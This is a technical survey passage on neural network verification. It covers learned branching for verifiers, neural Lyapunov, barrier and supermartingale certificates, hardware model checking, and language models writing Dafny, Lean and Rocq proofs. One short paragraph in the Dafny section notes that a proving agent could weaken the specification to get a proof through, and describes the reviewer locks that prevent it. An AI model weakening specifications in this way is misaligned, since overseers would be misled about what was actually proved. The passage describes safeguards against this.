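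The baseline was BaBSR, a hand-designed rule that estimates how much each split would tighten the bound. On 467 easy problems, the learned model reduced the average number of branches from 579 to 286 and the average time from 545 to 273 seconds. On 426 hard problems, the average time fell from 3,128 to 1,577 seconds, and the share that timed out fell from 41% to 22%. Further training during each run lowered that share to 18%. On the easy problems, each branch took a little under a second with either method, so the predictions added almost no time. SAT solvers make decisions so quickly that a prediction at each one would slow them considerably.

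The model also transferred to two larger networks, one wider and one deeper, where it again cut the average time by a little over 40%. These gains may be overstated, because Lu and Kumar used BaBSR to choose how much each image could change, looking for problems that were hard for BaBSR but still solvable. Any competing rule may look better on such problems than on a neutral sample.

### Reinforcement learning on the collision-avoidance networks

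Swisa and Katz wanted a model that could do better than the rules it imitated. They considered users who verify the same network many times, for example under different conditions, where one run could help with the next. They used reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to reduce its total penalty, and built their method into the verifier Marabou.

At each step, the agent receives a numerical description of the current case. This includes each undecided neuron's bounds and its scores under three hand-designed rules, as well as the number of undecided neurons, the depth in the search tree and the number of splits so far. The agent then picks an undecided neuron and one of its two states, active or inactive, and Marabou updates the bounds as usual.

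A fixed penalty for each split did not guide the agent well. Swisa and Katz instead wait until the search below a split is complete and then set the penalty to

(splits actually made) / (2^k − 1)

where k is the number of undecided neurons before the split, and the denominator is the largest number of splits that could have been necessary. In the example network, k is 2. Proving that y is at most 0.25 takes one split if the agent starts with n2, for a penalty of 1/3, and two if it starts with n1, for a penalty of 2/3.

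The fraction makes trees of different depths comparable, but it becomes tiny near the top of a large tree. With 50 undecided neurons, even a subtree with a million splits gives a penalty of only about one billionth. The agent probably learns little from this about early splits, where mistakes do the most harm. In the experiments, a hand-designed rule called Pseudo-Impact made the first three splits for every method, including the agent.

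Trial and error alone took too much computation and produced no overall gain. Swisa and Katz therefore trained the agent to imitate the choices of the hand-designed rules for the first 5,000 steps. The agent then took 40,000 steps of its own, while the weight on imitation gradually fell. Training each agent took about two hours on a single processor.

They trained one agent for safety queries and another for robustness queries, all on the ACAS Xu networks. The 180 safety queries apply four properties to each of the 45 networks. The 3,000 robustness queries all concern one network and ask whether its advice stays the same when the input changes by up to 0.08, 0.09 or 0.1, for 1,000 random inputs. After setting some queries aside, Swisa and Katz reported these results, with a limit of one hour per query:

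| Splitting rule | Safety queries solved (of 170) | Average time | Robustness queries solved (of 2,970) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned agent | 147 | 693 s | 2,848 | 328 s |
| Polarity | 143 | 771 s | 2,826 | 349 s |
| BaBSR | 145 | 776 s | 2,794 | 377 s |
| Pseudo-Impact | 107 | 1,347 s | 2,407 | 750 s |

The reported savings range from 5.88% to 56.20%, both on the robustness queries. The larger figure is relative to Pseudo-Impact, which did badly on these networks. Compared with Polarity, the fastest hand-designed rule on both sets of queries, the agent saved about 6% on robustness and 10% on safety.

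These savings may come from a small number of hard queries. The averages count each timeout as a full hour, and the agent had 22 fewer timeouts than Polarity on the robustness queries. Solving those 22 could have lowered the average by up to 27 seconds, which is more than the 21-second difference. The results show that the agent solved a few more hard queries within the hour, but not that it made the search shorter in general, since it needed slightly more solver iterations than Polarity on average in both sets.

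### Do leading verifiers use learned branching?

In *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, De Palma, Bunel, Kumar and colleagues (2021) introduced a stronger hand-designed rule than polarity or BaBSR, later known as Filtered Smart Branching (FSB). The verifier uses a quick-to-compute score to shortlist neurons, then applies a fast bounding method to compute the bounds that would result from splitting on each. They found that FSB was competitive with the learned strategy and avoided the extensive training it requires.

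One reason is that the new software could solve hundreds of bounding problems at once on one graphics processor, which made a reduced form of strong branching fast enough to use. Lu and Kumar had trained a model to imitate strong branching because strong branching itself was too slow.

Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, went a step further. FSB looks one split ahead. Their lookahead method simulates a split on each shortlisted neuron, then a second split within each resulting case, before it chooses. In Marabou, the score depends on how many other neurons become decided. If a split decides a neurons in one case and b in the other, the score is

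a·b / (a + b + 1)

A split that decides nine neurons in one case and one in the other scores about 0.8, while one that decides five in each scores about 2.3. The formula gives balanced splits higher scores because a single hard case can take up most of the remaining time.

Simulated splits can also yield facts that remain useful whichever neuron the verifier chooses. In the example network, a simulated split on n1 shows that y is at most 0 in one case and at most 1/2 in the other. Since the two cases cover every input, y is at most 1/2 overall. In Marabou, such bounds sometimes determine the state of a neuron without further splits. Davis and colleagues did not use this shortcut in alpha-beta-CROWN because it would be unsound with the way that program computes bounds.

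Lookahead is too slow to use everywhere, so the method applies it only near the top of the tree and then returns to a faster rule. It increased Marabou's time on one easy problem from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds, but cut the time on one hard problem from 538 to 66 seconds. Combined with BaBSR, it raised the number of solved problems from 30 to 47 out of 235, but it made little difference on networks that read handwritten digits. In alpha-beta-CROWN, it solved at most one more problem per test set than FSB, and was 15% to 24% faster on average on the problems that needed branch and bound.

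Neither alpha-beta-CROWN nor Marabou relied on learned branching before this work. Davis and colleagues name a hand-designed rule as the best available in each, FSB in alpha-beta-CROWN and Pseudo-Impact in Marabou. They did not test lookahead against learned rules, which they considered less comparable because such rules need training in advance and usually depend on the kind of problem they were trained on. They suggest that a learned model could instead produce the shortlist. A poor prediction would then do less damage, because the verifier would still compute the actual effect of each candidate.

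Other recent methods also don't use a trained model for this choice. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses a predefined rule to select neurons. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) changes the order in which the verifier examines the resulting cases. It prioritizes cases likely to contain a counterexample, using Monte Carlo tree search, which decides where to look next based on the results so far. A better order can end the search early if there is a counterexample, but if the property is true, the verifier still has to settle every case.

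### Predicting the bounds

A model can also help compute the bounds themselves. Although the bounds are part of the proof, this is safe if every value the model is allowed to output gives a valid bound.

The slope of the line below n1 in the example network is such a value. If a model predicted the best slope, 1/6, the bound on y would be 2/3. If it predicted 1, the bound would be 7/3, which is still true. A bad prediction makes the bound loose, so the verifier has to split more often or return "unknown". The verifier must reject slopes outside the permitted range, because a line with such a slope could rise above the neuron's real output.

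Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, applied this idea to values that need no such limits. They wrote verification as a search for the input that violates the property most. Layer k computes its output x_{k+1} from its input x_k by a function h_k, and these equations link the layers. Dvijotham and colleagues drop the equations, let each layer's values vary freely within known bounds, and add a term for each layer to the quantity being maximized:

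λ_k · (x_{k+1} − h_k(x_k))

The multipliers λ_k are called dual variables. In any real run of the network, x_{k+1} equals h_k(x_k), so the added terms are zero. The relaxed problem therefore includes every real run with its true value, so its maximum is at least the true maximum for any choice of multipliers. Setting all the multipliers to zero gives the same result as interval arithmetic, which was a bound of 1 in the example. Good multipliers tighten the bound by penalizing mismatches between x_{k+1} and h_k(x_k).

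Earlier methods searched for good multipliers separately for each input. Dvijotham and colleagues instead trained a second network to predict them, alongside the image classifier they wanted to verify. The classifier learned both to label images correctly and to be easy to verify. Any guarantee comes from the formula, so it is valid even if the second network predicts poor multipliers.

They measured success by an upper bound on the share of test images that an attacker could make the classifier mislabel with small changes. On handwritten digits, the bound was 4.44% with the better of two kinds of learned multipliers and 5.00% with all multipliers set to zero. The corresponding bounds were 41.52% and 45.92% on photographs of house numbers, and 70.79% and 72.21% on CIFAR-10. These modest improvements don't isolate the effect of the predictions, because each version had its own classifier.

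Training the classifier for verification mattered much more. For a classifier trained only to resist known attacks, the method could prove nothing, so the bound was 100%. But the verifiable classifier was less accurate, mislabeling 51% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 26% for one trained in the ordinary way.

Prediction also saved time during training because it replaced a separate optimization for every image. The method took 6 minutes to match an earlier result on handwritten digits that had taken 5 hours on a slightly slower processor. A user verifying a finished network, however, may be willing to spend minutes on a single property. Alpha-beta-CROWN tunes its slopes with gradient methods instead of predicting them.

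### When training pays off

Swisa and Katz's agent saved about 21 seconds per robustness query and 79 seconds per safety query compared with Polarity. At those rates, it would take roughly 350 robustness queries or 90 safety queries to save the two hours spent on training. A hand-designed rule would therefore be better for someone who checks only one property of one network.

Training a model is more worthwhile if it also works on new networks, but there is limited evidence that it does. Lu and Kumar's model worked on larger networks without retraining, though these were trained on the same kind of images. Lu and Kumar also assumed that the verifier's method of computing bounds would stay the same, so a better method might require a new model. Swisa and Katz's safety agent handled 45 networks, but all have the same architecture and belong to the same collision-avoidance system. Swisa and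 Katz leave transfer between networks of different sizes and designs to future work.

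## Neural certificates for controllers and reinforcement learning agents

Researchers train neural networks to guide a verifier's search and, for controllers, to serve as certificates. A certificate lets a verifier prove a property of a long run by showing that one step from any relevant state makes progress, as measured by the certificate. A verifier could instead chain all the steps together, as Akinwande and colleagues do, but that computation quickly becomes too large for long runs.

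### What each kind of certificate proves

The oldest kind is the Lyapunov function, which goes back to Aleksandr Lyapunov's work of 1892 on the stability of motion. It gives every state a number that behaves like energy. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, state the conditions for a system that changes continuously:

- V(x) = 0 at the goal
- V(x) > 0 at every other state
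- dV/dt ≤ 0 as the system runs

If the system can rest at the goal, these conditions prove stability, which means a system that starts close enough to the goal stays close to it. If V also strictly decreases at every state except the goal, the system converges to the goal.

A barrier function proves safety. It is a function h that is at most 0 at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and satisfies

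dh/dt ≤ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. When h reaches 0 it cannot rise any further, so the system never crosses into the unsafe states. A barrier function doesn't show that the system gets anywhere, and a car that never leaves its parking space can have one.

A ranking function proves that a program terminates. It assigns each state a non-negative integer that decreases at every step, so the program can take only finitely many steps. Versions for other liveness properties let the number stay the same at some steps.

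Systems subject to chance need a different kind of certificate, because a worst-case proof fails if even an absurdly unlikely run of bad luck would break the property. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected value at any later time, given everything that has happened so far, is no higher than its value now. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, use one to bound a probability. Their V is never negative, is at most α at the start and at least β at every unsafe state, and falls on average until the system reaches the target. The system then reaches the target without entering an unsafe state with probability at least

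1 − α/β

With α = 1 and β = 10, the probability is at least 90%, because a quantity that starts at 1, never goes below 0 and does not rise on average has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10.

### Why train a network, and why check it everywhere

For most of the theory's history, engineers designed these functions by hand, which takes intuition and luck. A method called sum-of-squares programming automates the search, but it works only for systems with polynomial equations and scales poorly as the number of variables grows. Neural networks can take far more varied shapes, and training can push them towards meeting the conditions. If V should fall by at least ε when the system moves from x to x′, the learner can use the penalty

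ReLU(ε + V(x′) − V(x))

which is zero if the condition holds and positive if it doesn't. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, use penalties of this kind with a small extra margin.

A penalty of zero on every training sample does not prove that a certificate is valid, because violations may lie between the samples. Dawson and colleagues mention "provably safe" control of more than 1,000 agents with learned certificates, but Mandal and colleagues class such multi-agent work among methods that learn from data without a formal check. These methods rely on the idea that violations become rarer as the data grows, so they cannot guarantee that a certificate is valid. A guarantee requires a sound checker that covers every state in the region.

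### The learner-checker loop, step by step

In a simple example, a system has one state variable, x. At each step, x changes to 0.5x plus an error between −0.1 and 0.1. The system starts with |x| at most 1, and the target is |x| at most 0.25. A certificate for reaching the target is a function V that is bounded below and falls by at least a fixed positive amount at every step from outside the target, whatever the error.

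The learner is a network with two ReLU neurons and two weights, a and b:

V(x) = a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x)

Suppose the first training samples are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The learner could return a = 1 and b = −1, which makes V(x) = x. This V falls at all three samples, so the penalty is zero. The checker then searches all states outside the target for one where V might not fall, and finds x = −0.8. The next state after −0.8 lies between −0.5 and −0.3, so V rises by at least 0.3.

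The learner adds −0.8 to its samples and trains again. In the worst case the state moves from −0.8 to −0.5, and V changes from 0.8b to 0.5b. That is a fall only if b is positive, so the learner might now return a = b = 1, which makes V(x) = |x|. For x between 0.25 and 1, the checker finds that V falls by at least

x − (0.5x + 0.1) = 0.5x − 0.1

This is smallest at x = 0.25, where it equals 0.025. The same holds for negative x by symmetry, so there is no counterexample and the loop ends with a proof.

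The certificate also bounds the time to reach the target. V starts at no more than 1 and falls by at least 0.025 per step, so the system reaches the target within 0.75/0.025 = 30 steps. This bound is valid but loose, since the true worst case is four steps, in which |x| goes from 1 to 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25.

The example also shows why simulation is a poor substitute for the checker. If the target were |x| ≤ 0.15, V(x) = |x| would no longer be a valid certificate, because an error of +0.1 at every step would hold the state at 0.2 forever. A simulation with random errors would almost never produce that sequence of errors.

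If the errors are random, the same V can give a lower bound on the probability that the system reaches the target safely. Suppose the errors have no upper limit but an average size of 0.1. Outside the target, V still falls by at least 0.025 on average. If states with |x| of 5 or more are unsafe, the system reaches the target without entering them with probability at least 1 − 1/5, or 80%.

Chatterjee, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić published a learner-verifier framework for stochastic systems in 2023. As Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu describe it in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025), the learner trains the controller and the certificate together, and the verifier returns counterexamples until the certificate passes or time runs out. The verifier can cover infinitely many states by checking a grid of points and using a limit on how quickly the functions can change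 between them.

In the example, checking the points 0.3, 0.4 and so on up to 1.0 is enough for positive x. V falls by at least 0.05 at each of them. Every state between 0.25 and 1 is within 0.05 of a grid point, and over that distance the fall can shrink by at most 0.025. Checking eight points on each side therefore proves the condition everywhere. But for a system with six variables, a grid with 16 points per variable would have almost 17 million points.

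### Docking a spacecraft

Mandal and colleagues used the loop on a controller trained by deep reinforcement learning. The controller uses two thrusters to steer a spacecraft towards another one in orbit. The state has two variables for position and two for velocity. The spacecraft has to reach a square 0.7 meters wide around its target without breaking a speed limit that decreases as it gets closer.

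Ordinary training did not produce reliably safe controllers. In 4,000 simulated runs for each of seven network designs, all but the smallest network docked almost every time. But the share of safe runs ranged from 5% to 100%, with no clear relation to network size.

The certificate covers safety and liveness together. For some numbers α > β and ε > 0, it must satisfy three conditions:

- V(x) ≤ β at every starting state
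- V(x) ≥ α at every unsafe state
- V falls by at least ε at every step from a state outside the goal where V(x) ≤ β

V starts at β or below and only falls from there, so the spacecraft cannot enter an unsafe state before it reaches the goal. V also has a lower bound, so it cannot fall forever, and the spacecraft must eventually get there.

To make learning easier, Mandal and colleagues used what they call filtering: they fixed V in advance at a low value in the goal and a high value in the unsafe states, so the network had to learn only its values elsewhere. The controller had two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, and the certificate had two of 30 each. In each round, they trained both networks until the penalty was zero, then used the verifier Marabou to search for counterexamples. They added points near each counterexample to the training data and repeated the process for up to 12 hours.

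They made five attempts for each starting region. Without filtering, only one attempt succeeded, in the smallest region. With filtering, all five succeeded when the spacecraft started within 2 meters of the target along each axis, and two succeeded when it started within 3 meters. None succeeded for 4 or 5 meters.

Chaining certificates extended the range of starting points. Each new controller covers a larger region and only has to bring the spacecraft into the region that the previous certificate covers, where the previous controller takes over. Five such stages covered starting points up to 11 meters away along each axis. The fastest of five runs took 5.7 hours and the average was 7.7 hours. Both figures count only the fastest run of each earlier stage, so the total computing time was longer.

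The proofs show that the spacecraft eventually docks, but they give no useful limit on how long it takes. Mandal and colleagues set ε, the minimum decrease in V per step, to one ten-millionth, so V could take ten million steps to fall by 1. In their simulations, controllers of about this size docked in 50 to 60 steps on average. With ε this small, rounding errors in the checker could also matter more than usual.

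### Chance in continuous time

Earlier neural supermartingales assumed that time advances in discrete steps. Physical systems move continuously, and a stepwise approximation can grow or shrink at a different rate from the real system. Neustroev and colleagues therefore worked with continuous time. For a system with one variable, steady drift f and random fluctuations of strength g, the expected rate of change of V(x) is

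f·V′ + ½·g²·V″

where V′ and V″ are the first and second derivatives. The second term comes from the randomness, and it can decide the outcome. In one of their examples, a quantity grows at a rate of 0.4 times its own size. Left alone it grows without limit, but random fluctuations proportional to its size make it shrink towards zero if their strength is above about 0.89. A certificate that ignored the second term would miss this.

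The condition involves a second derivative, so the certificate network needs smooth activation functions. The |x| from the small example would not qualify because it has a kink at zero.

The checker divides the state space into boxes and uses interval arithmetic to bound V and its expected rate of change in each. If the bounds fail to prove the condition in a box, the checker halves the box along every dimension and tries again. It often had to split boxes this way because the bounds on the rate of change are much looser than those on V.

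Neustroev and colleagues certified two systems with two state variables each: an inverted pendulum with a neural controller, and a pair of fluctuating quantities, of a kind common in financial mathematics, controlled by a simple formula. For the pendulum, training needed about 3 checks, which took about 15 seconds each on average. For the other system, it needed about 11 checks, averaging about 21 seconds each. Each split turns one box into four when there are two variables, but would turn it into 4,096 if there were 12.

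### Checking the certificate while the system runs

A full check of a certificate covers many states that the system will never visit. Henzinger and colleagues proposed checking only the states that the system could reach soon. They tested this on a satellite approaching another satellite, a system with three position and three velocity variables, and used ReLU neural networks as the barrier functions.

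Checking these certificates in advance became slow as the networks grew. An existing tool took 50 seconds for a network with two layers of eight neurons and 253 seconds for one with four such layers. It had not finished after two hours for a network with eight layers of 16 neurons. It took only six seconds for a network with 16 layers because it found the certificate invalid.

Every 0.1 seconds, the runtime monitor computes a region that contains every state the satellite could reach within a set time, given its thrust limits. It doesn't need access to the controller. If the region includes an unsafe state, the monitor finds the nearby boundary of the area the certificate marks as safe. It then checks the barrier conditions there, one activation pattern at a time, which keeps each check quick. If a check fails, the monitor raises a warning and a backup controller can take over.

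The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average when looking up to 200 steps (20 seconds) ahead. It also found faults in the certificate that the other tool could not resolve in two hours. It raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when looking 40 steps ahead, and in 164 when looking 200 steps ahead.

The guarantee is weaker than that of a full check, since it covers only the next few seconds. It also requires every check to finish within 0.1 seconds, and an average of 16 milliseconds does not ensure that. A warning helps only if the backup controller can still save the system, and Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the controller may fail when the satellite is already close to leaving the safe region.

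### Closed-loop verification in 2026

Other tools verify controllers without a certificate. They compute reachable sets, which enclose every state the system could be in at each moment up to a fixed time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four such tools on 12 benchmark systems. The controller networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the largest systems have 12 state variables. The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the tools solved essentially the same ones, although JuliaReach had become much faster on several.

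No tool was best on every problem, as the times for these proofs show:

| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | not proved | 67 s | 825 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
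| Spacecraft docking | 4 | not proved | no result | not proved |

The difficulty of verification depends on more than the number of state variables. Two tools verified a quadrotor with 12 variables, but no tool solved the docking problem, which has four. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure to the docking problem's nonlinear speed limit.

Mandal and colleagues proved an easier version of the docking problem. Their controller was much smaller, and its starting points were at most 11 meters away along each axis, compared with 70 to 106 meters in the competition. They also replaced the speed limit with a linear approximation and could retrain the controller whenever a proof failed, whereas the competition tools had to verify a fixed controller. The navigation results also suggest that the way a controller is trained affects how quickly it can be verified. The robust controller was trained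 on whole sets of states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the ordinary one.

The VerticalCAS benchmark tests whether an aircraft that follows a network's advice keeps its distance from another aircraft, a question Katz and colleagues left open in 2017. It uses nine small networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend. In the test, one aircraft is about 130 feet above another and descending towards it. The specification requires the two to be more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten seconds.

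For a pilot who always chooses the middle permitted acceleration, the tools proved the property for the two slower of the four initial descent rates and found violations for the two faster ones. For a pilot who always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together, the property holds only for the slowest rate. In these violations the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting, so they are not near-collisions. But the violations depend on how the pilot responds, which a proof about a single network output would not cover.

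The result also depends on the model of the environment. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds, and three tools proved that it meets the specification. The fourth tool, immrax, can only model a controller that updates continuously. The same network violates the specification under that assumption.

A certificate depends on its model in the same way. In the small example, the proof assumes errors of at most 0.1. If the real errors can reach 0.2, the state can stay at 0.4 forever and never enter the target. The runtime monitor also depends on a model, which it uses to predict where the satellite could go.

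### Neural certificates for digital hardware

Digital circuits largely avoid this problem, because the design file specifies how every stored bit changes at each clock tick. In 2024 Giacobbe and coworkers introduced neural model checking, which trains neural ranking functions to prove liveness properties of such designs. *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to safety properties by having the network represent an invariant as well. Both methods verify circuits rather than AI models, and the only neural network is the certificate.

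The method first translates the negation of the specification into a Büchi automaton, a small machine that reads the circuit's signals as it runs. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, explain how such automata represent requirements on infinite runs. Here, the automaton accepts a run if the run violates the specification, which it detects by visiting certain accepting states infinitely often. The certificate has to show that no run of the circuit can do this. It consists of an invariant, which is a set of states, and a rank for each state in the set, and it must meet four conditions:

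- The invariant contains every starting state.
- No step leads out of the invariant.
- The rank never rises.
- The rank falls at every step from an accepting state.

Since the rank cannot fall forever, the circuit can visit accepting states only finitely many times.

Giacobbe and colleagues illustrate this with a counter that starts at 0 and increases by one each tick. A signal a is on while the count is below 60, and a signal b comes on at 60. The specification requires a to stay on until b comes on, and b to come on eventually. The rank is 61 minus the count while the circuit is waiting for b, and 0 afterwards. It falls at every tick of the wait, so the wait must end. The invariant rules out the other possible violation, in which a goes off before b comes on. It excludes the states where this has happened, and no step from a state inside the invariant leads to them.

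A single network represents both the rank, which is its output, and the invariant, which is the set of states where the output is at most a learned threshold. To find the weights, the learner gives the conditions for all samples collected so far to a constraint solver instead of using gradient descent. It starts with a linear function and adds neurons only if no suitable weights exist. An SMT solver then checks the conditions over all states and returns any counterexamples. Linear functions alone were enough for 48% of the tasks, while the full method solved 87%.

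Giacobbe and colleagues tested the method on 634 tasks from 11 circuit designs, with a limit of five hours per task. It solved 554, compared with 540 for nuXmv, the best of the three conventional tools. Its advantage in speed was larger. It was faster than every conventional tool on 61% of the 209 tasks that combined safety and liveness, and at least 100 times faster on 43% of them.

It had no such advantage on pure safety tasks, where it solved 190 of 206 and two of the conventional tools solved all 206. On one design, the newer method solved none of the 16 liveness tasks, while the 2024 version solved 15. The designs are textbook-level circuits, and Giacobbe and colleagues leave industrial-scale designs to future work. The method cannot yet handle systems with procedure calls or dynamic data structures, which rules out most ordinary software.

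## Proofs written by language models

Language models can now write proofs about ordinary programs. Such a proof is usually a long text in the language of a proof assistant or a similar tool, and for decades people had to write most of it themselves. In CompCert, a verified C compiler, the proofs take up eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that experts spent years on the specification of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, before any proof mattered.

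### Proving a small program correct

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. This Dafny program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```
method SumTo(n: nat) returns (s: nat)
  ensures 2*s == n*(n+1)
{
  s := 0;
  var i: nat := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant i <= n
    invariant 2*s == i*(i+1)
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

The line that starts with "ensures" is the specification. The two invariant lines belong to the proof, and Dafny checks them much as Lamport checked his assertions about the message buffer. Both hold at the start, when i and s are 0. One pass through the loop raises i by 1 and adds the new i to s, so 2s grows from i(i + 1) to i(i + 1) + 2(i + 1). That equals (i + 1)(i + 2), the same formula with i + 1 in place of i. The loop stops when i is no longer below n. Since i is at most n, it equals n at that point, and the second invariant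 becomes the specification. Dafny translates each of these checks into a formula and passes it to the SMT solver Z3.

If the programmer leaves out the first invariant, the program is still correct but the proof fails. The second invariant alone doesn't rule out i being greater than n when the loop stops, so Dafny reports that it could not prove the postcondition. A language model can read that message, add the missing line and run the verifier again.

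Lean works in smaller steps. The model writes a tactic, a command that changes the current goal, and Lean returns either the goals that remain or an error. Suppose the same sum is a recursive function, sumTo. The model can start with induction, which leaves one goal for n = 0 and another for the step from k to k + 1. For the second goal, Lean supplies the assumption 2·sumTo(k) = k(k + 1), which does the work that the loop invariant did in Dafny. After the model unfolds the definition and applies the assumption, it still has to prove

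k(k + 1) + 2(k + 1) = (k + 1)(k + 2)

A tactic for linear arithmetic fails here because the goal multiplies k by itself, but a tactic for algebraic identities succeeds. On a harder goal, the model can go back and try a different step, or first prove an intermediate fact as a separate lemma.

### Testing an invariant before proving it

In a large program, a failed proof may mean that an invariant is false, that it is true but too weak, or that the solver ran out of time. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) therefore had Claude test its invariants before trying to prove them. Their checker runs a Python version of the algorithm on random inputs and looks for any part of an invariant that is false in a state the program reaches.

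It also looks for parts of the proposed invariant that are true but that a pass through the loop might not preserve. For the sum program, a model might propose that s is never 2, which is true because the sums run 0, 1, 3, 6 and so on. But the checker can take the real state i = 0, s = 0 and change s to 1. No real run reaches this altered state, but the proposed invariant still holds in it, and one pass through the loop then makes s equal to 2, so the proof would fail. The checker also tests whether each part is needed for a pass to preserve the rest of the invariant.

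An agent struggling with a proof could make it easier by weakening the specification. To prevent this, a person reviews the preconditions and postconditions, and a tool then locks them and every definition they depend on. The definitions must be locked because loosening one can weaken a specification without changing its text. Other tools reject new axioms, as well as statements that tell Dafny to assume a fact without proof.

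Wesselink and colleagues applied this workflow to 37 published algorithms, mostly about graphs, using Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Many of the proofs took between a few hours and a few days. One was for the Hopcroft–Tarjan triconnectivity test, which determines whether a graph stays connected after losing any two nodes. A person supervised the agent and sometimes redirected it, for example by asking it to look for facts that several unfinished parts had in common. Even when every part had been proved separately, the complete file could overwhelm the solver.

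### From single steps to teams of agents

The first language models for theorem proving predicted one step at a time. OpenAI's GPT-f (2020) suggested the next step for a given goal, and a separate search program tried out the suggestions. Researchers later added reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for each completed proof. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned to find Lean proofs in this way. In 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry program together reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

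More recent systems often use a general-purpose model without special training and let it operate Lean as a tool. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that in 2025, when Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was new, it could complete many complex proof steps but still needed a human "project manager".

In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) measured how much tools help models on a benchmark of 423 Lean specifications. For each one, the model must write a program and prove that it meets the specification. With reasoning turned off and the benchmark's original procedure, newer closed models from US companies did about as well as older ones. Results improved greatly when Yao put the models in a loop with tools, including a search of Lean's mathematics library, and kept improving as the number of permitted calls rose. With 50 calls per specification,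 GPT-5.4 solved 95.0%.

Yao also tried two forms of tree search, one branching from partial proofs and the other from the full contexts of subagents, meaning everything each had read and tried so far. Branching from contexts solved more specifications of medium difficulty than a single agent and used fewer tokens. The single agent did better on the hardest specifications, which Yao attributes to its working on one problem without interruption. Only about 21 specifications remain unsolved, so the benchmark can hardly distinguish between stronger models, and Yao calls for harder problems drawn from modern code.

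A very large proof needs many agents, and they have to divide the work without delaying each other. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes one way to do this. Each unit of work was a "card" containing a single theorem statement, and the platform added a proof to the card once it had accepted one. A shared graph recorded the dependencies between theorems. Anthropic kept the statements and proofs in separate files, which made compilation faster. It also gave each statement a plain-language description so that agents could find and reuse it.

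Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. Without this check, agents could have spent days trying to prove a false statement, even though the kernel would never have accepted a proof of it. The agents also checked each other's planning. On the fourth day, one agent noticed that a lemma marked as a few days' work depended on a theorem marked as months of work.

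### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to verify existing software on a large scale in October 2026. They used the libraries' existing fuzz tests instead of writing a separate specification for every library, which would have taken a great deal of expert time.

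A fuzz test is a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to a library. A second program, the fuzzer, runs the test on huge numbers of generated strings and watches for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this continuously for open-source software. Each test implies a specification, since its author expects that no input will make it crash. The corresponding theorem has the form

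for every input b under 64 MB, the compiled test program run on b exits normally

In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), a normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion (a check that a programmer has written into the code). The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them.

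In a project that took a few weeks, Claude proved theorems of this kind for 239 fuzz tests in 123 libraries, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). A test program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction, according to the Russian news site OpenNET (*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026). The proofs are too long for anyone to review, but they don't need review if the kernel is sound and people have checked the theorem and the definitions behind it.

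Those definitions include a model of the computer. The proofs concern machine code for RISC-V, an open processor architecture, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. They assume that the models of RISC-V and of how Linux responds to the program's requests are accurate. They also assume that the program runs in a single thread, contains all the library code it needs in one file, and has a fixed amount of memory. The theorem doesn't cover a server that uses the same library in several threads, or an ordinary laptop or phone, because a compiler produces different machine code for its processor. The proof is still good evidence about the shared source code, but it doesn't rule out a fault that appears only in the version compiled for another processor.

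The security company Zellic and its partner V12 have started to close that gap for x86, the architecture of most PCs and servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program running as a Linux process, including its standard C library. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind, and notes that x86 is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. From the start, the project aimed to combine language models with expert guidance in a workflow that others could reuse on larger programs.

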